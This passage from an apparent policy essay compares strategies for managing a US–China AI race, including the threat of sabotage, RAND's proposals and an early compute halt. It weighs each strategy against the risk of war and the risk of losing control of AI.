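MAIM is weakest in a crisis because a state can gain by attacking early. It is better at slowing the race, since the leading state has less to gain by hurrying if it expects sabotage. Any delay also gives researchers more time to learn how to control AI, but the threat of sabotage is meant to prevent one state's dominance rather than a loss of control. Barnett and Scher point out that even if the United States and China credibly gave up seeking an advantage over each other, both might still rush to superintelligence for the money.

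The RAND plans have nearly the opposite strengths. If neither side can do much damage by striking first, a crisis is less likely to lead to an attack, but neither side has much reason to stop racing. Mazarr would say that gradual progress makes the race less frightening. That eases the fear of being conquered, but a slower race can still end with an AI nobody controls.

An early limit looks best in theory. Barnett and Scher rate a world that can halt AI development, and does so, as low in both the risk of war and the risk of losing control of AI, and they rate threatened sabotage as worse on both. But the halt is the plan they favour, and they also call it difficult to implement. Another weakness, in a crisis, is that it would gather most of the world's advanced chips at known sites. A government that expelled the inspectors could quickly start a large training run, and its rivals would know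 which sites to attack. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips, which might force a cheater to spend a decade or more rebuilding, but decided to keep them so that people could go on using today's AI.

Governments can adopt more than one of these plans, but the order matters. A state that has already moved its frontier training into bunkers has less to fear from breaking a later limit on compute, because the coalition's last resort is to disrupt the project, and bunkers make that harder. Better attribution and backups for civilian services don't create this problem, so an undecided government could start with those.
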